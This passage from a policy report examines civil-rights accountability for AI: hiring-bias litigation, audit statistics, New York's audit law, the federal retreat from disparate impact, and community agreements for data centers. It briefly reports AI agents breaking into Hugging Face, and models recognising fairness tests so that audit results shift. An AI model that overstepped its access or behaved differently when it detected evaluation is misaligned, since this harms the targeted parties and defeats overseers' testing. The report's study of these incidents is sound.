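The case also shows how hard it is for outsiders to get the evidence. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the customers own it under their contracts. She also ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's internal bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated it, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026). Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. A group with the right Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, to see whatever the regulator sees, might get further than the plaintiffs did, but only if the regulator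 had the data. For a tool built on a frontier model, the group would also need evidence from the model's developer.

It is unclear how far Lin's reasoning would apply to that developer. Employers do not hand the job of rejecting candidates to OpenAI merely because a vendor uses OpenAI's model, and OpenAI may not know that the vendor works in hiring. The law firm Fisher Phillips stressed in *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit* that the 2024 decision does not make every software vendor or AI developer an agent.

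However, a general model can introduce bias of its own, unlike a spreadsheet. Researchers have found that some language models rate identical résumés differently when only the name changes, and a vendor that buys access to such a model usually cannot retrain it. The vendor can change its instructions, test the results or switch to another model, but the developer could correct the bias for every vendor at once. The California committee warned of this kind of dependence, in which a flaw or bias in one of a few widely used models could affect a whole sector, such as healthcare or finance.

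### Liability for developers and deployers

In July 2026, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and 29 other groups asked Congress to make both developers and deployers liable for disparate impact. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) argues that proving an AI system discriminated on purpose is nearly impossible. If the law required that proof, companies would be better off not finding out what their systems do. The request was urgent because in April 2025 President Trump had ordered federal civil-rights enforcers to stop using disparate impact. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, had supported Mobley's agent theory a year earlier.

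The groups did not define "developer", so it is unclear whether their proposal would cover frontier companies. A definition limited to whoever builds the system that screens people would cover Workday but usually not OpenAI, while one that included whoever trained the underlying model would cover both.

The letter's list of causes suggests that responsibility should depend on the kind of mistake. A frontier developer chooses its training data, so it could be responsible for data that leave people out or reflect past discrimination. A vendor is more likely than the developer to give too much weight to a minor qualification, or to label applicants as qualified only when they resemble past hires. An employer or public agency could take a system that works in one place and use it somewhere very different. A rule that made everyone liable for every mistake would give the frontier developer a reason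 to test its model for bias, but it might also lead the developer to ban all hiring uses, including helpful ones.

The letter's specific examples are all narrow uses, such as home valuation, applicant screening and predictive policing. The groups make a strong case for liability where such systems are built and used. To extend that liability to a frontier developer, they would need to show that a vendor used the developer's model and that the model contributed to the unequal results.

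### Infrastructure: pollution from data centers

Frontier models need large data centers, and the power plants that supply them can pollute the air of people who have never used AI. The NAACP, for example, has sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over its gas turbines in Mississippi. A developer that runs its own turbines controls the pollution directly. One that rents computing power has less control, because the cloud company chooses the site and the utility chooses the fuel, though a very large customer can pressure both.

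A group would need the turbines' permits, records of when they ran and measurements of the air nearby. It would not need access to the model, because the turbines would pollute just as much if they powered an aluminum smelter. People who live near a data center therefore have a good claim to a say in its permits, but living there gives them little claim to a say in how xAI tests Grok.

### What 2026 changed

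In a May 2025 paper, the California committee described the risks of automated decisions as "concrete, common" and those of frontier models as "for the moment, speculative and remote", though potentially catastrophic. But the paper also listed deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and environmental damage among the harms that general-purpose models had already caused. These existing harms weaken the case for a simple division of labor in which civil-rights groups watch automated decisions and other experts watch frontier models.

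The Grok images made the contrast even harder to defend, because within about seven months of the hearing a frontier developer's own product was causing a concrete and common harm. The other half of the contrast weakened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but it happened to a real company, so people can no longer dismiss every loss-of-control risk as speculative. An AI-assisted pandemic remains hypothetical.

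Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, cited both events to argue against self-regulation in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*. In it, policy director J.B. Branch called for mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reports and regulators with the power to remove dangerous systems. These remedies suit Grok and the Hugging Face attack because in each case a single developer could have changed the system. They would do little for someone who was denied an apartment because of a tenant-screening score unless the rules also covered the company that sold the score.

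## How discrimination audits work and what they have found

An organization usually needs a discrimination audit to show that a tool or model treats people unequally. The audit tests whether a system treats people differently, or produces different results for them, by race, sex, disability or another protected trait. It covers one kind of decision, such as who gets a job interview, whereas a civil-rights audit reviews a whole company.

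Auditors use two main methods. Some invent applicants who are identical except for their names and compare how the system treats them. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the names must be the reason. Others compare the results for each group in the records of real applicants from a system in use. Those records show what happened to actual people, but the groups may also differ in experience or in the jobs they applied for.

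### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer rejects someone because she is Black. Disparate impact, which Derek Mobley alleges against Workday, concerns unequal results. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains how to argue a disparate impact case under Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The plaintiff has to identify a specific practice that causes the unequal results. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. If a delivery company rejected most women because they could not lift 100 pounds, it would have to show that its drivers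 lift that much, and it could still lose if a 50-pound test worked as well.

The impact ratio measures how unequal the results are. It is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

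Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) counts as evidence of disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has called this four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio helps only with the plaintiff's first task. It doesn't establish whether the practice is necessary for the job, so an audit alone can't settle whether an employer broke the law.

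### An audit step by step

Suppose a civil-rights group wants to know whether a language model favors white applicants when it shortlists résumés. The audit has seven steps:

1. **Choose the decision, the groups and the measure.** The group decides to compare Black and white applicants by the share who make the shortlist. It should write this down before it sees any results, because an auditor who tries enough comparisons will eventually find one that suits her.
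2. **Get access.** Anyone can pay to send requests to most commercial language models. A hiring vendor's tool is harder to reach, as the plaintiffs in the Workday case found.
3. **Build matched inputs.** The group makes two copies of each résumé, one with a name common among white Americans and one with a name common among Black Americans.
4. **Run the test.** The model gets each copy separately, with the same instructions.
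5. **Test for significance.** The group works out how easily chance could have produced the gap.
6. **Publish.** The report should include the method and the data, so that the company and other researchers can check it.
7. **Retest.** An audit describes only the version of the system that the auditors tested, and developers replace their models often.

The matched-résumé method comes from labor economics. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. An audit of a language model uses the same method, with the model in place of the employer.

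Say the model shortlists 45 of the 100 résumés with white-associated names and 30 of the 100 identical résumés with Black-associated names. The impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67, which is well under 0.8. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the group calculates a z-score, the size of the gap divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance (the standard error). The model shortlisted 75 of 200 résumés overall, a rate of 0.375, so:

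- standard error = √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.068
- z = (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.068 ≈ 2.2

This result is significant by the usual convention, which requires a z above 1.96 because chance alone would produce a gap that large in only 5% of audits.

If the group had used only 40 résumés for each set of names, and the model had shortlisted 18 and 12, the rates would still be 0.45 and 0.30 and the ratio would still be 0.67. But the standard error would rise to about 0.108 and z would fall to about 1.4. An unbiased model would produce a gap this large about one time in six, so the audit would be only weak evidence of bias. It wouldn't show that the model is unbiased either, since a larger audit might find the same gap and show that it is real.

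This calculation treats the two groups of résumés as independent, although each résumé is paired with one in the other group. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) instead uses McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the model accepted one résumé and rejected the other. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white-named résumé was accepted and *c* is the number in which only the Black-named résumé was accepted, the statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 is significant.

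In the example with 100 pairs, *b* − *c* has to be 15, but different numbers of split pairs can produce that difference. If the model split 25 pairs, 20 one way and 5 the other, the statistic is 7.8, which is strong evidence of bias. If it split 65 pairs, 40 one way and 25 the other, the statistic is 3.0, which is not significant. In the second case, the model is so erratic that a difference of 15 could easily be due to chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart if an auditor publishes only the selection rates.

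### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known discrimination audit of AI is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research. It tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess whether a face is male or female. The usual test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and graded each person's skin on a scale that dermatologists use.

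Overall, the three programs were right about 88% to 94% of the time. But IBM's program misjudged 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while none of the three misjudged more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. This gap did not show in the overall figures, which averaged over everyone, and comparing only men with women, or only darker with lighter skin, would have shown just part of it.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the programs. All three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5%. The contrast suggests but does not prove that publicly naming the companies pushed them to improve. Five companies are a small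 sample, and the three in the first audit may have tuned their programs to do well on that kind of photograph.

This is the strongest evidence that outsiders with no legal power can change what AI companies sell by auditing it. Buolamwini was an academic as well as an advocate, and her Algorithmic Justice League publicized the results. But the conditions were also favorable. Each photograph had a correct answer, which a shortlist of job applicants does not. Anyone could buy access to the programs, and the companies had no good reason to defend the errors.

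### Name and dialect audits of language models

One of the most careful recent audits found little bias by name. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests described job applications, credit files and emergency patients that differed only in the person's name. The models had to rate each case from 1 to 5, give a yes-or-no decision or rank four candidates. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, of which one or two would probably look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, none remained significant. When the models rated applications one at a time, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale than those with white names, a tiny gap in the opposite direction from the one civil-rights groups usually worry about.

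An audit may find no bias because its method is not sensitive enough to detect it. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted biases of known size in the data for emergency patients. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Their result therefore rules out large biases better than small ones. They also tested race only through names, and only with short, fixed instructions, so they warned against treating the result as proof of fairness.

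The researchers found that the design of the audit mattered at least as much as race did. Being listed first helped a candidate by about 0.11 places in a ranking of four, roughly twice the largest effect of race or sex on that measure, although chance could explain the difference between the two effects. When the four candidates had identical applications, the models ranked them as equal every time, and when asked an open question, they described 89% of these requests as tests of fairness or bias. The researchers got around this by mixing in applications of varying quality, after which the models said unprompted that they were in a fairness test only 2% of the time. Capability evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities, have a similar problem with models that recognize a test.

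Vohra and Ravikiran caught a common mistake in their own work. Rewording the instructions seemed to hurt Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the Black and white names had been attached to different applications. When they compared equivalent applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

Gao and colleagues, finance researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, tested more models, including older ones. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles for 6,006 real job postings, each pair differing only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. Fourteen models, playing the part of a hiring manager, had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A similar test with twice as many pairs compared men with women. Some of the results, as differences in percentage points between the callback rates, were:

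| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favor of white names | 1.92 in favor of men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favor of Black names | 2.12 in favor of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favor of Black names | 0.18 in favor of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favor of Black names | 0.03 in favor of women (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 0.14 in favor of Black names (not significant) | 0.11 in favor of men (not significant) |

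GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one to favor white names. Its bias was similar in size to that of human recruiters. An experiment with about 83,000 applications to Fortune 500 companies, on which Gao and colleagues based their study, found a gap of 1.6 points in favor of white applicants. Every newer model showed either no clear gap or a gap in favor of Black names. The largest was 3.01 points, for a small Llama model from Meta.

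The researchers suspect that developers changed the pattern during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior, but they did not test this. They consider a bias in favor of Black applicants unfair too. Many of the models were small and cheap, and none was a developer's flagship model of late 2026. But an employer with thousands of résumés to sort might well choose a cheap model.

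These gaps are statistically significant mainly because the samples are huge. GPT-3.5-turbo favored the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a difference very unlikely to be chance. Yet if it had called back half of the white applicants, a gap of 2.12 percentage points would give an impact ratio of about 0.96, well above the four-fifths threshold. An overseer needs both measures, because the ratio would miss a small bias that affected millions of applicants, and a significance test can flag a bias too small to matter.

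*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) surveys earlier audits, which disagreed with one another. One found that, across 42 kinds of request, models gave worse advice to people whose names suggested they were women or members of a racial minority, and the worst advice to Black women. Another used 750,000 prompts about hiring and pay and found that models favored white women's names. In 2023, researchers at the developer Anthropic tested the company's own model on 70 kinds of decision and found that it favored women and minorities, and that instructions not to discriminate reduced the gap. The studies used different models, questions and measures, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

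Names are also a weak signal of race. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models text with the same meaning in African American English and in standard English, without mentioning the writer's race, and found that the models made less favorable decisions about speakers of African American English. Models that responded carefully to explicit mentions of race were still prejudiced against the dialect. Other researchers found that nine models could infer demographic traits from the prose of résumés after names and similar details were removed. A vendor that strips names from applications may therefore remove the evidence an auditor would look for while leaving some of the bias in place.

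Academics ran most of these audits, and the main exception is Anthropic's. A developer can test its model before release and fix the problems it finds, but outsiders learn only what it decides to publish. Civil-rights groups have contributed more to studying how companies use models than to testing the models themselves, often by working with academics. For example, Lena Armstrong and Danaë Metaxa, who had audited a GPT model for hiring bias, wrote *Auditing the Audits* with ACLU staff. A group that wanted to oversee a frontier developer could get technical skill through similar partnerships.

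The best recent evidence suggests that most current general-purpose models do not mark down Black names, so civil-rights and AI ethics groups can't assume that they do. These groups have a stronger case about dialect bias and about hiring tools in actual use, where the instructions, settings and applicants differ from those in a laboratory.

### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City was the first government to require bias audits of commercial AI. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless they have had it audited for bias and notified applicants, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023. Each year, an independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by race, by sex and by the two combined, and the employer must post a summary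 online. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules, stressed that employers would have to account for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers.

In the fall of 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

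The researchers could not say that the other employers had broken the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions, including those of people. Two companies could use the same software and truthfully give different answers about whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said it did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a company has complied.

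Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.8. But commercial auditors told the researchers' colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Posting a bad ratio could help someone sue the employer, while the researchers estimated the maximum fine for not posting at about $547,500 a year, which may be less than the cost of losing a discrimination case.

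Gerchick and colleagues, the ACLU staff and academics, spent hundreds of hours gathering all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less at odds with the Cornell figure than it seems, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if just one is low. The low ratios all involved race, or race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the disadvantaged group was non-white and the comparison group was white. The rest showed no clear pattern.

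Even these figures may understate the problem, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.9, while another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 45 / 150 = 0.30 and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the worst case for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as the others.

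The law allows auditors to use made-up "test data" when there are too few real records, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't reveal whether the tool is biased. The law also lets auditors pool the records of different employers and different jobs, which can hide disparities. For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for sales jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 1.0, indicating no disparity, because the tool selected 80 of 200 applicants from each group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticizes the city's guidance for this reason and recommends measuring the ratio for each position, as employment standards already do.

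The law failed to require several things that would have made the audits more useful:

- **A pass mark.** An employer may keep using a tool with any impact ratio, as long as it publishes the ratio.
- **Duties for vendors.** The law binds employers, who usually rent the software and often can't give an auditor access to its inner workings or training data.
- **Coverage of other groups.** The audits leave out disability, age and pregnancy. Industry lobbying helped to keep them out, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite.
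- **A public archive.** Employers post their own audits wherever they like on their websites, and some have replaced an old audit with a new one at the same address.
- **A right to sue.** Job seekers can complain to the city but can't enforce the law themselves.

The rules also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

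Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city department that called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the department struggled to spot violations when employers disclosed nothing, so applicants often did not know software had screened them.

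Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They work for DCI Consulting, one of the busiest sellers of these audits, and the firm would benefit from stricter enforcement.

New York's experience suggests that a law requiring frontier developers to audit their models for bias would work poorly if developers could decide which models it covered and what to publish. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies file their audits with the enforcing agency, which would post them all on one public web page. An outside group with a recognized role could then check that page for missing audits, instead of searching company websites one by one as the students and the ACLU team had to.

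### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While New York was requiring companies to measure disparate impact, the federal government was abandoning it as a basis for liability. Following President Trump's April 2025 order, agencies removed it from their rules in 2026. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unlawful. It reasoned that the Constitution does not allow liability for unequal results alone, without regard to an employer's likely intent. According to Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), the opinion would allow unequal results only as a clue to intentional discrimination. The department argued that fear of disparate impact claims pressures employers to consider race in hiring, which is itself a form of discrimination.

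The Transportation and Labor Departments soon dropped disparate impact from their rules for organizations that receive federal money. In July the Education Department did the same for schools, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported. On October 28, the EEOC voted 2–1 to withdraw its guidance on criminal records, in which it had warned employers that rejecting everyone with a record could unlawfully exclude Black and Hispanic applicants, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026).

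The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. It sent the final withdrawal rule to the White House for review on October 16 and planned for it to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

None of this changes Title VII, which only Congress can amend. Private plaintiffs such as Derek Mobley can still bring disparate impact claims, and so can state regulators under their own laws. But a person who suspects that software rejected her unfairly can no longer count on the federal government to investigate. That makes civil-rights groups and their lawyers more important, but also leaves them with more cases than they can take.

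Losing data could damage audits more than losing the guidelines. The EEOC has also proposed to stop requiring employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect people by race and sex, and to end the EEO-1 report, an annual count of each large employer's workers by race, sex and type of job. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that these proposals must still go through public comment. If the EEOC adopts them, the main federal requirement to collect applicants' race and sex may disappear, and auditors can't calculate an impact ratio without that data. They could still run tests with invented names, but those tests can't show what happened to real applicants.

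The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has gone further and suggested that efforts to prevent bias might themselves be illegal. A December 2025 executive order told it to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI companies to alter "truthful outputs". In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the FTC reasoned that people expect an AI system to pursue the objectives they give it, so a company that steers the answers toward other objectives is probably deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law.

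On July 31 the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They pointed out that the commission did not cite a single consumer whom a company had deceived by complying with a civil-rights or AI law. The only state AI law the commission named was Colorado's, which the state had largely repealed before it took effect. The organizations also argued that companies could no longer safely obey state law, because the FTC might take action against them for doing so, and that the threat could extend to old civil-rights laws against disparate impact. They gave the hypothetical example of a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects similar Black ones. Under the FTC's theory, they said, a company that tried to fix the system might be deceiving its customers.

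The objection about evidence is convincing, because the commission's theory depends on what consumers believe and the commission offered little proof of that. The groups are also right that reducing bias need not make a system less accurate, at least in some cases, such as the patient-scoring software that used cost as a stand-in for illness. Their description of AI bias as something that mostly burdens Black and brown people is less well supported. They cited studies of ChatGPT and image generators from 2023 to 2025, and the results of Gao and colleagues suggest that developers may since have shifted some models slightly in the opposite direction. A defender of the FTC's proposal could cite those results as a sign of steering, but Title VII already covers that problem. It protects white applicants as well as Black ones, so a hiring tool that favored either could be challenged without arguing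 that consumers were deceived.

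## Answering to a community

New York's hiring law gave job seekers some information about the tools used to evaluate them but little power to act on it. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a relationship in which some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability therefore requires standards and sanctions as well as information. Both sides must also accept the standards and the judge's right to apply them.

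Accountability in this sense works after the fact. Grant and Keohane contrast the American president's veto, which blocks a law before it takes effect, with impeachment, which punishes a president for past conduct. A civil-rights group that had to approve a model before its release would have something like a veto. A group that could get the developer fined afterward would be holding it to account, though the prospect of a fine might also make the developer more careful beforehand.

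Community accountability means that affected people can get information from, judge and sanction those who act on them or on their behalf. A frontier developer acts on people when, for example, its model ranks their résumés. A civil-rights group overseeing the developer would act on their behalf. Such a group can demand accountability from OpenAI while being barely accountable to its own constituents, so the two relationships need separate tests.

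### The civil-rights audit of Facebook

Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, went through a long civil-rights audit before it was a frontier developer, after civil-rights groups and some members of Congress asked for one. The company hired Laura Murphy, a former ACLU executive, to lead it in May 2018, according to Ortutay (2020), in *Facebook civil rights audit finds 'serious setbacks' marred progress*. Murphy worked with a team from the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax, led by Megan Cacace.

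In the first six months of the audit, Murphy collected concerns from more than 100 civil-rights organizations, and most of the agenda came from them. The audit covered voter suppression, hate speech, advertising, staff diversity, algorithmic bias, privacy and the lack of any permanent civil-rights staff. Facebook assigned three employees to manage the work full-time and more than 15 others to help (Murphy and Cacace, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, 2020). The auditors looked only at the United States and the main Facebook app, leaving out Instagram and WhatsApp. At first, the company had not promised to publish anything, and its top managers were not much involved. Both changed under pressure from advocates, and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, took charge.

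Sandberg (2020) called the review independent in *Making Progress on Civil Rights*, her response to the final report. The report was critical enough to support that description, but Facebook had chosen the auditors, and they agreed to continue consulting for the company.

Murphy and Cacace credited Facebook with broader rules against voter suppression, a new policy on interference with the 2020 census, and a ban on explicit praise for white nationalism. They also praised a March 2019 settlement under which Facebook stopped letting advertisers of housing, jobs and credit choose their audience by age, gender or zip code. That change was due in good part to lawsuits, since the settlement resolved four of them.

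The auditors lost their influence when they opposed something the company's leaders wanted. In September 2019 Facebook confirmed that it would keep exempting politicians from fact-checking. In May 2020 it left up three posts by President Trump that the auditors believed clearly broke its rules, including two about mail-in voting. They objected strongly but could not overrule the decision, and Facebook had not reversed it when their report came out in July. They called the company's approach to civil rights "too reactive and piecemeal."

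Some civil-rights groups tried to sanction Facebook themselves by organizing an advertising boycott. Grant and Keohane expect this kind of pressure to work best on companies with well-known consumer brands, and Facebook seemed an ideal target. More than 1,000 advertisers joined in July 2020, but Facebook's revenue kept growing because it sold ads to millions of businesses.

Murphy and Cacace's most important recommendation was a civil-rights review of every product by people with the power to pause or stop a launch. Facebook had agreed to add civil-rights questions to some of its existing product reviews, but all but one of those reviews were voluntary. It had also agreed to hire a vice president for civil rights, and the auditors warned that one person could not do the job without a team.

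Facebook did hire a vice president, Roy Austin, in January 2021. That November, Austin (2021) counted 117 actions and recommendations from the audit in *Following Through on Meta's Civil Rights Audit Progress*. Meta had carried out 65 of them, was working on 42, was still evaluating eight and had rejected two. His team had grown to nine people and was developing a review process for new products. These figures suggest the audit had real effects, though Meta was assessing its own progress and the count gives minor changes the same weight as major ones.

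Much of this did not last. The auditors had welcomed a separate Responsible Innovation team, which looked for potential harms in new products, but Meta closed it in 2022 (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). The team had more than 20 members and had advised Facebook's dating service against a race filter, according to PC Gamer.

In January 2025 Meta ended its diversity programs and disbanded the team that ran them, according to an internal memo quoted in Platformer's *Meta just killed its diversity, equity and inclusion program*. Axios (2025) reported that Austin announced his departure the same week. He said members of his team would "continue their work" in different parts of the company, The Verge reported in *Meta's head of civil rights is leaving*. That is close to the arrangement the auditors had considered inadequate, in which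 civil rights is one part of a job mainly about something else.

Meta also announced that month that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. It had worked with more than 90 organizations and reportedly still offers fact-checking partnerships in other countries, according to a letter from House members published in August by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026). Marc Morial of the National Urban League called Meta's changes "a disturbing retreat" (Williams, 2025, *Meta's Retreat From Civil Rights is a Betrayal of Trust and Progress*). The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which is now separate from the NAACP, left Meta's civil-rights advisory group and complained that the company had not consulted it, according to BTW Media. Meta (2026) still discloses some of the information in its yearly human rights report.

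Meta's legal obligations were harder to drop than its voluntary programs. In June 2022 it settled a federal case over discrimination in how its system delivered housing ads. According to the Justice Department, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum at the time, and built a new system to reduce racial and other disparities in who saw the ads. A court was to oversee its compliance until June 27, 2026, well after the voluntary programs had ended.

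A newer settlement between Meta and 29 states over harm to children, which a judge approved in August 2026, went further. Meta expects to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, and an auditor chosen jointly by the company and the states will check its safety measures and publish summaries, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026). The agreement sets a standard, provides information and imposes a sanction, none of which Meta can withdraw when the political climate changes. But private citizens cannot sue under it, so Meta answers to the states rather than to the families.

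### Community benefits agreements

Affected people can also get enforceable promises without waiting for a state to sue. A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a company that wants to build something promises benefits to local groups. Companies sign because those groups can otherwise oppose their permits, zoning changes or tax breaks.

On January 8, 2026, the NAACP (2026) released recommendations on data centers, along with resources for negotiating agreements. It urges local activists to seek moratoriums where necessary, oppose non-disclosure agreements and attend zoning meetings, which could strengthen their negotiating position.

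NAACP's *Community Benefits Agreement Template* is a draft contract between a coalition of local groups and the operator, meaning whoever builds or runs the data center. It works roughly as follows:

1. The contract binds the operator, and any company that takes over the data center, until the site has closed and been cleaned up.
2. The operator reports every year on its energy and water use, its backup generators and their fuel, its emissions, and how much of the cost of upgrading the grid other electricity customers might bear.
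3. Independent experts study the environmental effects before permitting and at least every five years, and the effects on disadvantaged groups before approval and at least every three years.
4. The coalition sets up a community advisory board, most of whose members live or work in the affected area. The operator has no vote and cannot appoint or remove anyone. The board can demand documents, hear complaints and recommend outside experts at the operator's expense, and the operator has to answer its comments in writing, within 30 days in the draft.
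5. An independent auditor checks compliance at least once a year. The operator picks the auditor after consulting the board.
6. The operator pays into a community benefit fund before construction and every year afterward. Only the board can spend the money, on things like electricity bills, job training or clean water.
7. The operator accepts a yearly cap on water use, works toward fully renewable or zero-emission power, and fills about half of its jobs with local residents or shows that it tried.
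8. If the operator misses a report, the board gives it notice and 15 days to put things right. After that it pays a suggested $10,000 to $25,000 per reporting period or $1,000 to $2,500 per day, whichever is greater.
9. For a serious breach, the coalition can go to court or arbitration. A documented finding by the board or the auditor counts as presumptive evidence, so the operator has to rebut it.

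This contract contains all three parts of accountability. It also requires the operator to pay for lawyers and technical advisers who work only for the community, which addresses Ayres and Braithwaite's concern about groups that cannot afford their own experts.

The sanctions are weaker than they look. Even at the highest suggested rate, a year of missed reports would cost $912,500, which an operator spending billions on a data center could easily absorb. American courts may also refuse to enforce a fine in a private contract if it punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss. The template also lists suspended permits as a penalty, but only a government can suspend a permit, so the coalition would need the city's cooperation. The coalition does not promise to support the project in return, so the operator has little reason to sign unless local opposition could stop the project.

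Only one clause concerns what the AI does. The operator may not knowingly accept contracts that materially support activities harmful to civil rights, such as "mass surveillance programs that violate applicable law," and must certify its compliance every year. The clause would be hard to enforce, because a company that rents out computing power may know little about its customers' work, and the template protects most confidential customer information. A contract with neighbors is a good tool against pollution and high electricity bills, but it would give them little influence over a model whose users live around the world.

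The template also does not specify how the coalition picks the board. A resident who thinks the board is wasting the fund cannot vote its members out, and she cannot sue under the contract because it gives rights only to its parties. The board does have to meet in public and post its minutes. Its paid coordinator works at a community-based or "NAACP-affiliated" organization, so NAACP affiliates could benefit from agreements that the NAACP encourages.

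### Who can correct the overseer

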